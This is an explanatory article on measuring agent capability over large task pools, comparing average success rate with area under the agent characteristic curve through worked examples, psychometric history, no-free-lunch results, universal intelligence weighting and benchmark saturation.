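# Average success rate and area under the agent characteristic curve as measures of capability in very large task pools

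## Two ways to score an agent on many tasks

The average success rate and the area under the agent characteristic curve both summarize how well an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a computer program, does on a large collection of tasks. The average success rate is the share of tasks the agent solves, as in a school mark or benchmark score. To find the area, an evaluator ranks the tasks by difficulty, plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty and measures the area under the resulting curve. The two numbers carry the same information on a test with equally many tasks at every difficulty. Many tests have more tasks at some difficulties than at others, and for an unlimited pool of tasks it may be unclear what a representative selection would be.

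### Instances, pools and the average success rate

An instance, which psychologists call an item, is one concrete problem that an agent attempts and an evaluator scores. "What is 47 + 38?" is an instance, and so is one particular maze for a rat. The simplest scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, but values in between are also allowed. A task pool is the collection from which the evaluator draws the instances of a test. It can be finite, like a bank of 500 examination questions, or infinite, like the set of all additions of two whole numbers.

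For a finite pool, the average success rate is the number of solved instances divided by the number of instances in the pool. An unlimited pool allows no such division. There the evaluator first has to attach a probability to every instance, and the average success rate becomes an expected value:

average success rate = Σ p(μ) · R(μ)

Here μ stands for an instance, p(μ) for its probability and R(μ) for the agent's expected score on it. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, describes this as the more common way to evaluate AI systems. The finite case is the same formula with equal probabilities. In both cases the result is a unitless proportion between 0 and 1.

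### Difficulty, the curve and its area

A difficulty function gives each instance a number for how hard it is. For a memory test, the number might be how many objects the agent has to remember; for a school test, it might be the share of pupils who fail. The pool's difficulty mix is the proportion of instances at each difficulty level.

The agent characteristic curve plots one agent's success rate against difficulty. It is also called an agent response curve or a subject characteristic curve. One attempt at an instance yields only a pass or a fail, so a curve drawn instance by instance would jump between 0 and 1. Each point on the curve is therefore an average over a group of instances of similar difficulty. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, points out that a meaningful curve for one individual requires this averaging.

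Capability, in the sense used here, is the area under this curve. If s(h) is the agent's success rate at difficulty h, then

capability = ∫ s(h) dh, from h = 0 upwards.

When difficulty comes in separate levels, the integral becomes a sum over levels of the success rate times the level's width. The area is finite only if the curve falls to zero fast enough or the evaluator stops at some maximum difficulty.

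Since success rates have no unit, the area under the curve has the same unit as difficulty. Capability is therefore a number of objects if the evaluator measures difficulty by the number of objects to remember, or a number of bits if difficulty is in bits. An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a rectangular curve of height 1. Its capability is the difficulty at which the rectangle ends, so doubling that difficulty doubles its capability. A capability of 3 means that an agent's curve has the same area as the curve of an agent that always succeeds below difficulty 3 and always fails above it. An average success rate has no comparable interpretation, because 60% on one pool may be quite a different achievement from 60% on another.

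A short piece of algebra makes the relation between the two measures exact. As Hernández-Orallo shows, the average can be split by difficulty:

average success rate = Σ p(h) · s(h), where s(h) = Σ p(μ | h) · R(μ)

The inner sum runs over the instances of difficulty h, and p(μ | h) is the probability of drawing instance μ at that difficulty. The outer sum weights each level by p(h), the difficulty mix. The area keeps s(h) but replaces p(h) with the width of the level. The evaluator therefore no longer has to choose a difficulty mix, and the number of instances at each level no longer matters. The evaluator still needs a rule for sampling within a level, since the same agent could have different success rates on arithmetic and crosswords of the same nominal difficulty.

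### Agents X and Y

Suppose a test has 100 instances at each of five difficulty levels. Each level is one unit wide, so the scale runs from 0 to 5. Two agents, X and Y, attempt all 500 instances.

| Difficulty level | Range on the scale | Success rate of X | Success rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
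| 5 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Average success rate** | | **49%** | **53%** |
| **Capability (area)** | | **2.45** | **2.65** |

Agent X solves 95 + 90 + 50 + 10 + 0 = 245 instances out of 500, or 49%. Agent Y solves 70 + 65 + 60 + 40 + 30 = 265, or 53%. The area under each curve is the sum of the success rates, each multiplied by a width of 1, which gives 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0 = 2.45 units of difficulty for X and 2.65 for Y. Y's 2.65 covers only difficulties from 0 to 5. Its curve has not reached zero at 5, so harder instances might add to the area.

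Both measures put Y ahead, and by the same relative margin of about 8%. That is no accident. Let there be n levels, each of width w, with the same number of instances at each. The average success rate is then the sum of the n success rates divided by n, while the area is the same sum multiplied by w. It follows that

capability = n · w · average success rate,

and n · w is simply the length of the scale. Here the length is 5, and 5 × 0.49 = 2.45, just as 5 × 0.53 = 2.65. With equal numbers of instances at equally spaced levels, anyone who knows the average can work out the area, and the two measures can never rank agents differently. They part only when the difficulty mix is uneven. (Levels of unequal width do no harm as long as wide levels have proportionally more instances.)

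Because the two measures have different units, relabelling the axis changes only one of them. If the same five levels run from 0 to 50 instead of from 0 to 5, X still solves 49% of the instances, but its capability becomes 24.5. A capability reported without its scale is therefore as uninformative as a length without a unit.

Neither number shows how each agent's success varies with difficulty. X is nearly reliable on easy instances and useless on the hardest ones, whereas Y fails 30% of the easiest and solves 30% of the hardest. *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) warns that much information is lost when a single number summarizes results on many instances. This applies to the area as much as to the average. Measures of spread and generality recover part of the lost information.

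### Where the two measures come from

The idea of plotting what an individual can do against difficulty is about a century old. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues drew an intellect as a grid of 320 tasks, with 20 rows for 20 levels of difficulty and 16 tasks in each row. They shaded the squares for tasks the person could not do and wrote the time taken in the others. From this grid they derived three quantities. Altitude is the difficulty at which a person reaches a given percentage of success. Later authors call the altitude at 50% success the 50% threshold. (Agent X has its 50% threshold at level 3; that of Y lies between levels 3 and 4.) Width is the percentage of success at one level, which is the height of the curve there. Area is the total number of tasks done correctly, or that total as a percentage of all the tasks.

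The last definition, from 1927, uses "area" to mean a count of solved tasks, so it corresponds to today's average success rate and not to the area under the curve. Thorndike and colleagues knew that this count depends on how many tasks each level has. They imagined a person who gets full marks on the thirty easiest of forty levels and whose success rate falls to zero over the levels after that. If the list has 100 tasks at each of the easiest levels, rising to 2,000 at each of the hardest, this person masters 14,300 of 26,000 tasks (the book prints 14,200, apparently a slip). With 650 tasks at every level, the same person masters 21,580 of 26,000. The area under the curve is 33.2 levels in both cases.

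They also recognized that the true number of tasks at each difficulty level would be hard to find. They thought that "John is 5 years old now. How old will he be in 3 years?" was the same task as the same question about Tom, but in many other cases they could only say that two tasks differed somewhat. They compared a full count to enumerating all animal species. For their own mix of sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and comprehension, they roughly estimated that a high level of difficulty had at least a hundred times as many different tasks as a level half as high.

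In practice the problem seemed less pressing, because altitude and area were closely correlated among the people Thorndike and colleagues tested. Part of this correlation came from how they computed area, since they credited each person with full marks on all levels below those tested. They also assumed forty tasks per unit of altitude throughout, so their count divided by forty estimates the modern area. They said bluntly that a total score on the ordinary group tests of the day measured neither altitude nor width nor area, because nobody knew how the tasks were distributed over the levels.

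Psychometricians then mostly turned to item response theory, a family of models that jointly estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers from their results. Its standard plot, the item characteristic curve, shows how the chance of solving one item rises with a person's ability. The agent characteristic curve instead shows one person's performance across many items.

*The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) recounts how several psychologists arrived at the reversed curve independently. Mosier was the first, in the early 1940s. He treated a test-taker like a subject in a perception experiment, whose judgements waver around a threshold. The threshold had a reliability of 0.88 between two halves of the test, which Carroll describes as disappointing next to the reliability of counting correct answers. Mosier's index of how much a person wavered had a reliability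 of only 0.55, and Trabin and Weiss suspect that this figure discouraged further work for thirty years. Weiss revived the curve in 1973 as a "trace line" for computerised tests, Vale and Weiss renamed it the subject characteristic curve in 1975, and Lumsden proposed it again in 1977.

Trabin and Weiss gave 216 vocabulary items to 151 college students and divided the items into nine levels of 24 each. For over 90% of the students, the observed curve was close to the one that an item response model predicted from the student's estimated ability. This is good evidence that such curves are orderly in people, at least for students answering vocabulary items. Trabin and Weiss were interested in the exceptions. They described three imaginary people who all answer half of a test correctly, one with a steep curve and two who miss some very easy items and get some very hard ones right, and they proposed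 carelessness and guessing as possible explanations. Later work, such as Sijtsma and Meijer's *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research* (2001), also used the curve to find people whose answers do not fit the model. This research focused on the shape of the curve and made little use of the area under it.

The C-test, a test from around 2000 in which the subject continues a series of letters, used a sum over difficulties as its score. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) reprints some examples. The series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12 and continues with g. Each difficulty is a value of Levin's Kt, a measure from computer science that combines the length of a program that produces the series with the time the program takes to run, so it doesn't depend on the results of other test-takers. In preliminary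 experiments, people succeeded less often as difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their IQ scores.

The C-test score is

I = Σ hᵉ · s(h), summed over the difficulties h = 1 to H,

where s(h) is the share of correct answers among N randomly chosen series of difficulty h. The exponent e sets how much extra credit hard series earn. With e = 0 every difficulty has the same weight, and the score is the area under the curve for levels one unit wide. Applied to the five-level example, it gives 2.45 for X and 2.65 for Y, as before. With e = 1 the fifth level counts five times as much as the first, and the scores become 4.65 and 6.90, a much larger lead for Y. Equal weights are thus a choice too, though one that keeps the result in units of difficulty.

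In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo extended this scheme from letter series to tasks in which an agent acts on an environment, and worked out conditions under which the unweighted sum stays finite. The area has been called "capability" since 2021. The definition assumes no particular shape for the curve, so it applies both to a smooth decline like Y's and to the jagged results a program may produce when it solves some hard instances but fails on easier ones.

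## How the choice of tasks moves the average success rate

An evaluator can reverse two agents' ranking on average success rate by changing how many easy and hard instances the pool contains, even if each agent's success rate at every difficulty stays the same.

### The average as a weighted sum

The average weights the success rate at each difficulty level by that level's share of the pool. In the even pool of 500 instances, all five weights are 0.2. Suppose the evaluator adds 300 instances at level 1, so that level 1 has 400 instances and every other level has 100. Agent X now solves 380 + 90 + 50 + 10 + 0 = 530 of the 800 instances, and agent Y solves 280 + 65 + 60 + 40 + 30 = 475. If the 300 new instances are at level 5 instead, X still solves 245, because it fails all the new ones, and Y solves 355.

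| Pool | Average success rate of X | Average success rate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 instances at each level | 49% | 53% |
| 400 at level 1, 100 at each other level | 66% | 59% |
| 400 at level 5, 100 at each other level | 31% | 44% |

The capabilities are 2.45 for X and 2.65 for Y in all three pools.

Far fewer than 300 extra instances are enough to change the order. With 180 instances at level 1 and 100 at each other level, both agents solve 321 out of 580. If level 1 has more than 180 instances, X is ahead.

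The reversal is possible because the two curves cross. X leads by 25 percentage points at levels 1 and 2, and trails by 10, 30 and 30 points at levels 3, 4 and 5. The gap between the two averages is the mean of these five differences, weighted by the share of tasks at each level, so which agent leads depends on the difficulty mix. An agent that was better at every level would have the higher average under any mix, but its average could still vary widely. X's average can lie anywhere between 0 and 95%, and Y's between 30% and 70%, depending on the mix.

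The area also depends on which difficulty levels the evaluator includes, unless both curves have already reached zero by the highest level. If the evaluator had stopped the test at level 3, X would lead on both measures, with an average of 78% against 65% and an area of 2.35 against 1.95. Hernández-Orallo points out that two agents may swap places when the evaluator extends the range of difficulties.

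An IQ score also depends on the distribution of tasks in the test, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. The g factor, which psychologists derive from the correlations between people's results on different tasks, depends less on that distribution. But deriving it requires results from a population of test-takers, whereas an average success rate can be calculated for just one.

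### Adding items that nobody can solve

Unsolvable items count toward the average, so in the weighted sum they act like an extra level at which every agent has a success rate of zero. If they make up a share u of the pool, each agent's average is 1 − u times what it would be without them.

Adding 500 unsolvable items to the even pool therefore halves both scores. X solves 245 of 1,000 items, or 24.5%, and Y solves 265, or 26.5%, so Y's lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2. With 9,500 unsolvable items, the scores are 2.45% and 2.65%, which resemble the two areas only because of the pool size. Both averages tend to zero as the evaluator adds more unsolvable items.

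Y's score remains about 8% higher than X's as unsolvable items are added, but in practice the evaluator tests only a sample, and needs a much larger one to compare the agents. Suppose each agent takes its own random sample of instances and the evaluator wants the true gap to be twice the standard error of its estimate. This takes about 1,250 instances per agent in the original pool, about 3,800 with 500 unsolvable items, and about 50,000 with 9,500, when most of the sampled instances are unsolvable and don't help distinguish the agents.

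Instances that every agent solves have the opposite effect. Adding 9,500 of them to the even pool raises X to 97.45% and Y to 97.65%. The agents' abilities are the same whichever kind of instance is added, but a reader who sees only the averages would think the agents hopeless when the added instances are unsolvable and nearly perfect when every agent solves them. Unsolvable instances also complicate the curve, because the evaluator has to decide where to place them on the difficulty scale.

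### Unlimited pools have no average of their own

One could try to define the average over an unlimited pool without a probability distribution by listing the instances, computing the share solved among the first thousand, the first million and so on, and taking the limit.

This limit depends on the order of the list. If an agent solves infinitely many instances and fails infinitely many others, reordering the list can give the same agent any limit from 0 to 1 on the same pool. For example, the share solved tends to 1/2 if solved and unsolved instances alternate, and to 2/3 if the list repeats two solved instances followed by one unsolved. Both lists can include every instance exactly once because there are infinitely many of each kind.

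On some lists, the running share of solved instances has no limit. One example is a list with 1 solved instance, then 2 unsolved, 4 solved, 8 unsolved, and so on, each block twice as long as the one before. The running share keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3. Williamson (2023) extends probability theory to such sequences and works with the set of values to which the running share keeps returning. For this list, the result would be a range from 1/3 to 2/3 instead of a single average.

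If an agent solves only finitely many instances in an infinite pool, its average success rate tends to zero whatever order the instances are taken in. This limit is unhelpful because it doesn't distinguish a child who can add numbers up to 20 from a calculator that handles numbers of up to 12 digits. Each solves a finite number of additions, so both score zero.

An evaluator also cannot give infinitely many instances the same probability. If that probability were positive, the total would be infinite instead of one, and if it were zero, the total would be zero. Legg and Hutter (2007) conclude in *Universal Intelligence* that an evaluator who wants to average over infinitely many tasks must give some of them more weight than others. The evaluator then has to decide which tasks get more weight.

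### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

The tasks in a finite collection can all be given equal weight. For some collections, this seemingly impartial choice gives every agent the same average success rate. The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready introduced in the 1990s.

The theorems concern search problems in which an unknown function assigns one of finitely many values to each point in a finite set. The agent picks points one at a time, never repeating one, and learns each point's value before picking the next. It has no other information about the function. The evaluator scores the agent only on the sequence of values it finds. Under these conditions, all agents have the same average performance over all possible functions.

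For example, there are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. Whatever the agent has seen so far, exactly half of the functions that fit its observations have a 1 at any given point it has not yet tried, so its choice of the next point does not affect its chance of finding a 1, averaged over those functions.

Later work, reported by Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that equal weights on a set of functions make all agents equal if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint then proved that when the weights may differ, all agents perform the same on every measure of performance if and only if any two functions that are reshufflings of each other have the same weight.

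The four functions that have a 1 at exactly one of the four points form a set that is closed under permutation. If an agent succeeds when it finds the 1 within two tries, every agent has an average success rate of 50% on this set. Removing the function with its 1 at the fourth point leaves a set that is no longer closed. An agent that tries the first two points now succeeds on two of the three functions (67%), while an agent that begins with the fourth point succeeds on only one (33%).

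Sets of functions that are closed under permutation are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets in the four-point case are closed, and the fraction shrinks extremely fast as the number of points grows. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the problems people care about don't form closed sets, which rarity alone would not show. In most real problems, neighbouring points have related values. For example, a slightly longer bridge cable does not usually have an entirely different strength. If there is any limit on how steeply the functions in a set can change between neighbouring points, the set is not closed.

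Weighting all conceivable functions equally gives a poor measure, because every search agent would have the same average. The theorems give little support to the stronger conclusion that general intelligence is impossible, which Hernández-Orallo's 2019 article attributes to earlier work. That conclusion would require real tasks to satisfy the permutation condition.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that almost all functions on a large set of points are nearly random, with no pattern for an agent to exploit. An equally weighted average therefore gives most of its weight to tasks where skill cannot help. The effect resembles that of the unsolvable items, except that all agents score at the level of chance on these tasks.

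### Legg and Hutter's universal distribution

Legg and Hutter's own proposal is to give simple tasks more weight than complex ones. Their tasks are environments, in which an agent acts, observes the results and receives rewards that add up to at most 1. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Their measure is

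Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. This is a weighted sum like the average success rate, with rewards in place of successes. (The weights add up to at most 1, so it is an average up to a constant factor.) Every additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

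Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A polynomial of degree four also fits these numbers and continues with 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, so they make environments with simple descriptions more probable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim of covering a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

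A task can be complex in this sense and still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its long description gives it a small weight, but a difficulty scale based on the simplest successful strategy would put it at the very bottom.

The weights favour agents that do well in simple environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which would score very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

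How strongly this weighting favours simple tasks depends on the code in which the programs are written. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo calculates the weight of each complexity level h as the number of tasks at that level times 2^(−h). If there is only one task of each length, the first level has half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and so on. In a code of 4-bit characters with an end marker, each additional character lowers the level's weight by a sixteenth. With 12-bit characters, the weight falls by one part in 4,096, so nearby levels have almost equal weight. If every program in this code describes a different task, those of up to 100 bits carry only about 0.2% of the total weight.

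The choice of reference machine causes a further problem. Changing the machine changes a task's complexity by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit change multiplies or divides the weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that two agents may change places in the ranking when the reference machine changes, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

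Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observed that for any environment, some reference machine makes the agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They showed that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum under other weights that still qualify as universal. They also showed that for any strategy a computer can carry out, some universal weights bring its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

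One of their constructions shows why. They fix a strategy and put nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that strategy. Once the agent deviates, the reward drops to zero and stays there. An agent that begins with the prescribed actions does well, and every other agent does badly, however capable it is elsewhere. This is an extreme version of the example of X and Y, in which one task that suits one agent makes up almost the whole pool.

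The result shows that the formula alone does not prevent the choice of machine from distorting the ranking of agents, but such machines are contrived, and it does not show that two reasonable machines would rank real agents very differently. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice to machines with few states and symbols, but they did not regard the problem as solved. The choice of machine also matters in current work. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) warns that its ordering of language models is specific to its chosen reference and might not hold under an arbitrary change of machine or weights.

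Also, no program can compute K for every environment. An evaluator can approximate by sampling random programs to use as environments, but would still have to defend the choice of machine.

### When the average is the right measure

A third option is to weight tasks by how often they occur in real use. Here the average has a clear advantage over the area. Suppose a company wants either X or Y to handle its customer requests, and 60% of the requests are at level 1, 25% at level 2, 10% at level 3, 4% at level 4 and 1% at level 5. X would handle 85% of them successfully and Y 66%. If all successes are equally valuable, X is the better choice for this company, even though Y has the larger area.

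The company does not need to know these percentages. It can draw requests at random from its records, let both agents attempt them and count the successes. Each request is equally likely to be drawn, so an agent's expected success rate in the sample equals its success rate in the population, which makes the estimate unbiased. Nobody has to rate the difficulty of the requests, so a mistaken theory of what makes them hard cannot affect the estimate.

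Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, stress that this method requires no assumptions about how the agent works, only that the evaluator draws the test instances independently from the distribution of interest. By contrast, computing an area requires a meaningful difficulty scale.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate as well. With one attempt at each of n independently drawn instances and a success rate p, the standard error is

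√[p · (1 − p) / n].

A success rate of 49% on 500 random instances has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A difference of 4 points between two agents tested on separate samples of this size could therefore easily be due to chance.

Computer programs can often attempt the same instance many times, and it is tempting to reduce the uncertainty this way. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show what repetition can achieve. Let ρ be the agent's chance of success on a given instance and τ² the variance of ρ across instances. With r attempts at each of n instances, the variance of the average is

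[τ² + mean of ρ(1 − ρ) / r] / n.

More attempts per instance reduce only the second term, which comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same instance. The first term comes from differences between instances, and only more instances reduce it. If every instance at a level has that level's success rate, then for agent X τ² is about 0.154 and the mean of ρ(1 − ρ) is about 0.096. Making ten attempts instead of one at each of 500 instances lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 1.8 points. The same 5,000 attempts spread over 5,000 different instances would lower it to 0.7.

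Milletarì and Kundu also separate the average on a fixed benchmark from the average in a wider population of tasks. Enough repetitions will determine the first to any desired precision, but they cannot correct for a difference between the benchmark's task mix and the population's. In their example, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. The population average is 0.35 if the first task makes up three quarters of the population, and 0.65 if the second does. More attempts at the two tasks would not reveal which average applies.

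The choice of tasks is the main weakness of most published averages. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, note that benchmark designers typically choose items to cover a range of difficulties and to have answers that are easy to verify. That is sensible for a test, but the items are then not a random sample of the tasks users bring, so a benchmark average of 70% does not imply that a user will see 70% success. Even records of real use describe only one group of users over one period, and people may bring harder tasks once they have a better agent.

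### One agent under several distributions

An evaluator may need averages for several populations at once, such as when hospitals, schools and law firms all use the same model. Wu and colleagues ask how many test instances this takes. In the worst case, the populations have nothing in common and the evaluator has to test each separately. The number of instances then grows in proportion to m/ε² for m populations and a permitted error of ε, so ten populations need about ten times as many instances as one.

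If the populations overlap, one test can serve them all. The evaluator draws instances from a common distribution q and, for each population i, multiplies the result on instance z by pᵢ(z)/q(z). An instance that is twice as common in the population as in the test counts double. With this method the required number of instances grows roughly as

(1 + V) · log(m) / ε²,

where V measures how far the populations are from the best common distribution. It is zero if they are all identical and m − 1 if they have no instances in common. The number of populations itself enters only through its logarithm.

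For example, the evaluator can test X and Y on the even pool and then reweight the levels, which gives averages of 66% and 59% for the easier pool and 31% and 44% for the harder one. This requires no new tests as long as the instances within each level are of the same kind. V is at most 0.56 here, so the bound is at most about 1.6 times what it would be for three identical pools. Results by level are more useful than a single average because other people can apply their own weights to them.

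Wu and colleagues also prove that any summary of a finite test is limited, because an agent's errors may all lie in a small set of instances that the test misses. Random sampling can establish that an agent gets nearly all additions right, but not, in general, that it gets every one right without further assumptions about the agent.

### Averages at the ceiling

The weight of easy instances has become a practical problem in AI because agents improve while benchmarks stay the same. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Suppose two systems both solve the easiest 90% of a benchmark's instances, but one solves 60% of the rest and the other solves 80%. Their averages are 96% and 98%, only two points apart, although the first system fails on twice as many instances as the second.

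Esposito and Zhang put this into a simple model. They assume that an item distinguishes best between systems when its difficulty is close to what the leading systems can manage. Evaluators learn little from much easier items, which all of the systems pass, or from much harder ones, which they all fail. As systems improve, a fixed benchmark therefore has fewer and fewer useful items. Leaked items, whose answers a system may have seen in training, lose their value even sooner. The model offers a reason for saturation but no evidence of how fast it happens, though the history of language benchmarks fits it. Esposito and Zhang recall that systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, within eighteen months of its release.

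The ARC benchmarks, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, are a more recent case. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), several versions have reached their ceiling, and the designers had to rebuild the test completely. They made most of the puzzles by hand and judged difficulty by how well people did. Hernández-Orallo argues that any benchmark calibrated on people or current AI systems will either saturate soon or become circular.

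The area under the curve saturates just as the average success rate does. On the five-level test, an agent that can solve everything up to difficulty 5 and an agent that can solve everything up to difficulty 8 both score 100% and have an area of 5. The evaluator has to add harder levels to tell them apart.

When an evaluator adds harder levels, old averages are no longer comparable with new ones, but an old area remains valid for any agent whose curve had already reached zero. Suppose the evaluator adds three more levels with 100 instances each. The first agent's average drops from 100% to 62.5%, while the second's stays at 100%. Agent X, which already fails everything at level 5 and presumably everything above it, drops from 49% to 31%, but its area is still 2.45. The areas of the two strong agents are now 5 and 8, on the same scale as before.

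This advantage depends on being able to place new instances on the old scale, including those that no existing system can solve. A scale based on the share of people or models that succeed cannot place these unsolved instances, because they all have a success rate of zero. Hernández-Orallo's new test starts from the rule behind a sequence and estimates the item's difficulty in bits from how much it takes to describe and run that rule on a language model. This estimate is available before anyone has solved the item. Twelve language models took the first version, and their success rates fell as difficulty rose. The method could still produce items with verified answers across a range of about 190 bits beyond the reach of the strongest model.

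## Choosing the scale of difficulty

An evaluator must assign every instance a numerical difficulty before computing the area under the curve. This number can come from the instance itself, the effort needed to solve it, people's results or other agents' results. These sources require different resources and assumptions, and they may put the same instances in a different order. Even two scales that give the same order may space the instances differently, and the spacing alone can change which agent has the larger area.

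### Properties of the instance

The simplest difficulty function uses a feature of the instance, such as the number of digits in an addition, the noise in an image or the number of objects to remember. Computing it takes almost no effort and doesn't require any agent to have attempted the instance, so it also works for instances that no agent can solve. But the evaluator has to assume that this feature is what makes instances hard.

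*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses division to illustrate the risk of judging difficulty by the length of the numbers. The numbers in 13528/13528 are longer than those in 1252/626, but the first division looks easier because any number divided by itself is 1. An evaluator could add a rule that repeated numbers make an instance easier, but the rule would fail for exponentiation, since raising 13528 to the power 13528 is no easier than other exponentiations.

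Features work best as a scale of difficulty when the instances of a task differ in one respect, such as the number of objects in a memory test, but they work badly for mixed examination questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They computed nine features of each question's text, including the rarity of its words, its grammatical depth and the amount of step-by-step reasoning it seemed to require. Together these features explained 3.6% of the variation in how hard the questions were for 1,000 language models. A statistical model that used the full text of the question and its answer options explained about 13%. Paquin and Jain conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. Their evidence does not establish this, because they used a small text encoder and a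 stronger one might do better.

### The effort of the shortest adequate solution

Another approach is to measure the effort needed to find a way of solving the task. In one version, a task's difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest program that performs it acceptably, and the evaluator has to define "acceptably". For example, researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions and many other animals on choosing between two panels with different numbers of dots. A program that counts the dots always chooses correctly. To find the panel with fewer dots, Hernández-Orallo also tried a program that throws random points at each panel and chooses the one where fewer points hit a dot. It was right 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10 and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies accept 80% as success. By that standard 50 points are enough and 10 are too few, but a stricter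 standard would require a different program and so give the same task a different difficulty.

Program length alone ignores running time. The shortest program for sudoku tries every possible way of filling the grid, which would take far too long. Levin's Kt, the measure behind the C-test, therefore adds a term for time:

Kt = the smallest value of L + log₂ S among all acceptable programs,

where L is the program's length in bits and S is the number of steps it runs. The logarithm comes from the cost of searching for the program. A search through all programs in order of length has to try roughly 2^L of them before it finds one of length L. Running each for S steps takes about 2^L · S steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is L + log₂ S. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps thus has a value of 30, and each further unit doubles the effort of the search.

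An evaluator can in principle calculate such a difficulty before anyone attempts the task, and it doesn't change when new agents are tested, but the calculation is hard. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, notes that the shortest program for a sequence is generally impossible to compute, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Kt avoids this problem, but finding the best program takes exponential time. In practice, evaluators use a very small programming language or generate each instance from a rule they already know.

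A task's difficulty also depends on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's weights do, and this can matter a lot on a short test. If two letter series have difficulties of 9 and 12, a different reference machine that added 4 to the first and nothing to the second would reverse their order.

The shortest solution of a single instance does not show how hard the instance is, because a program that always prints "2" solves both 6/3 and 1252/626. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines an instance's difficulty relative to the whole task. The evaluator finds the best program for each tolerated level of error on the task, then tries these programs from the most tolerant level to the strictest and gives the instance the difficulty of the first one that solves it. A simple program that handles only arithmetic and geometric progressions can continue the letter series aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, so the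 second series is harder. Hernández-Orallo offers this as one workable definition among several. All of them assume that an instance is harder for an agent when a method for solving it takes more effort to find, which may not hold for an agent that already knows the method.

### Human time and success

An evaluator can also ask people to attempt the instances and record how long they take or what share of people fail. Solving time is measured in units everyone understands, and some recent measures of AI progress use it. Both measures depend on who is tested, since a task that takes a specialist ten minutes may take a beginner a week. An evaluator who uses them also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the agent.

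Human data take a long time to collect. If half of all people can solve an instance, an evaluator needs about 100 people to estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A test of 500 instances would then take 50,000 attempts, or 5,000 hours of work at six minutes each. Even then, the evaluator would learn little about the hard end of the scale. If one person in 1,000 can solve an instance, there is a 90% chance that all 100 will fail, and the evaluator cannot then distinguish it from an instance that nobody can solve.

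Time and success may also give different estimates of difficulty, as when an instance is quick to attempt but most people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo objects to mixing them because they have different units. If a task has a difficulty of 8, measured in logarithms of steps, it is unclear what a difficulty of 0.3, measured as a proportion of failures, would mean for one of its instances.

### The results of other agents

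Evaluators of AI systems most often estimate difficulty from the results of other AI systems. This requires no human participants, but it can take considerable computation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks. On most of them, they ran 12 language models up to 32 times per question, or up to 192,000 attempts for a benchmark of 500 questions. Evaluators must wait until other agents have attempted the instances, and they cannot rank the difficulty of instances that all those agents fail.

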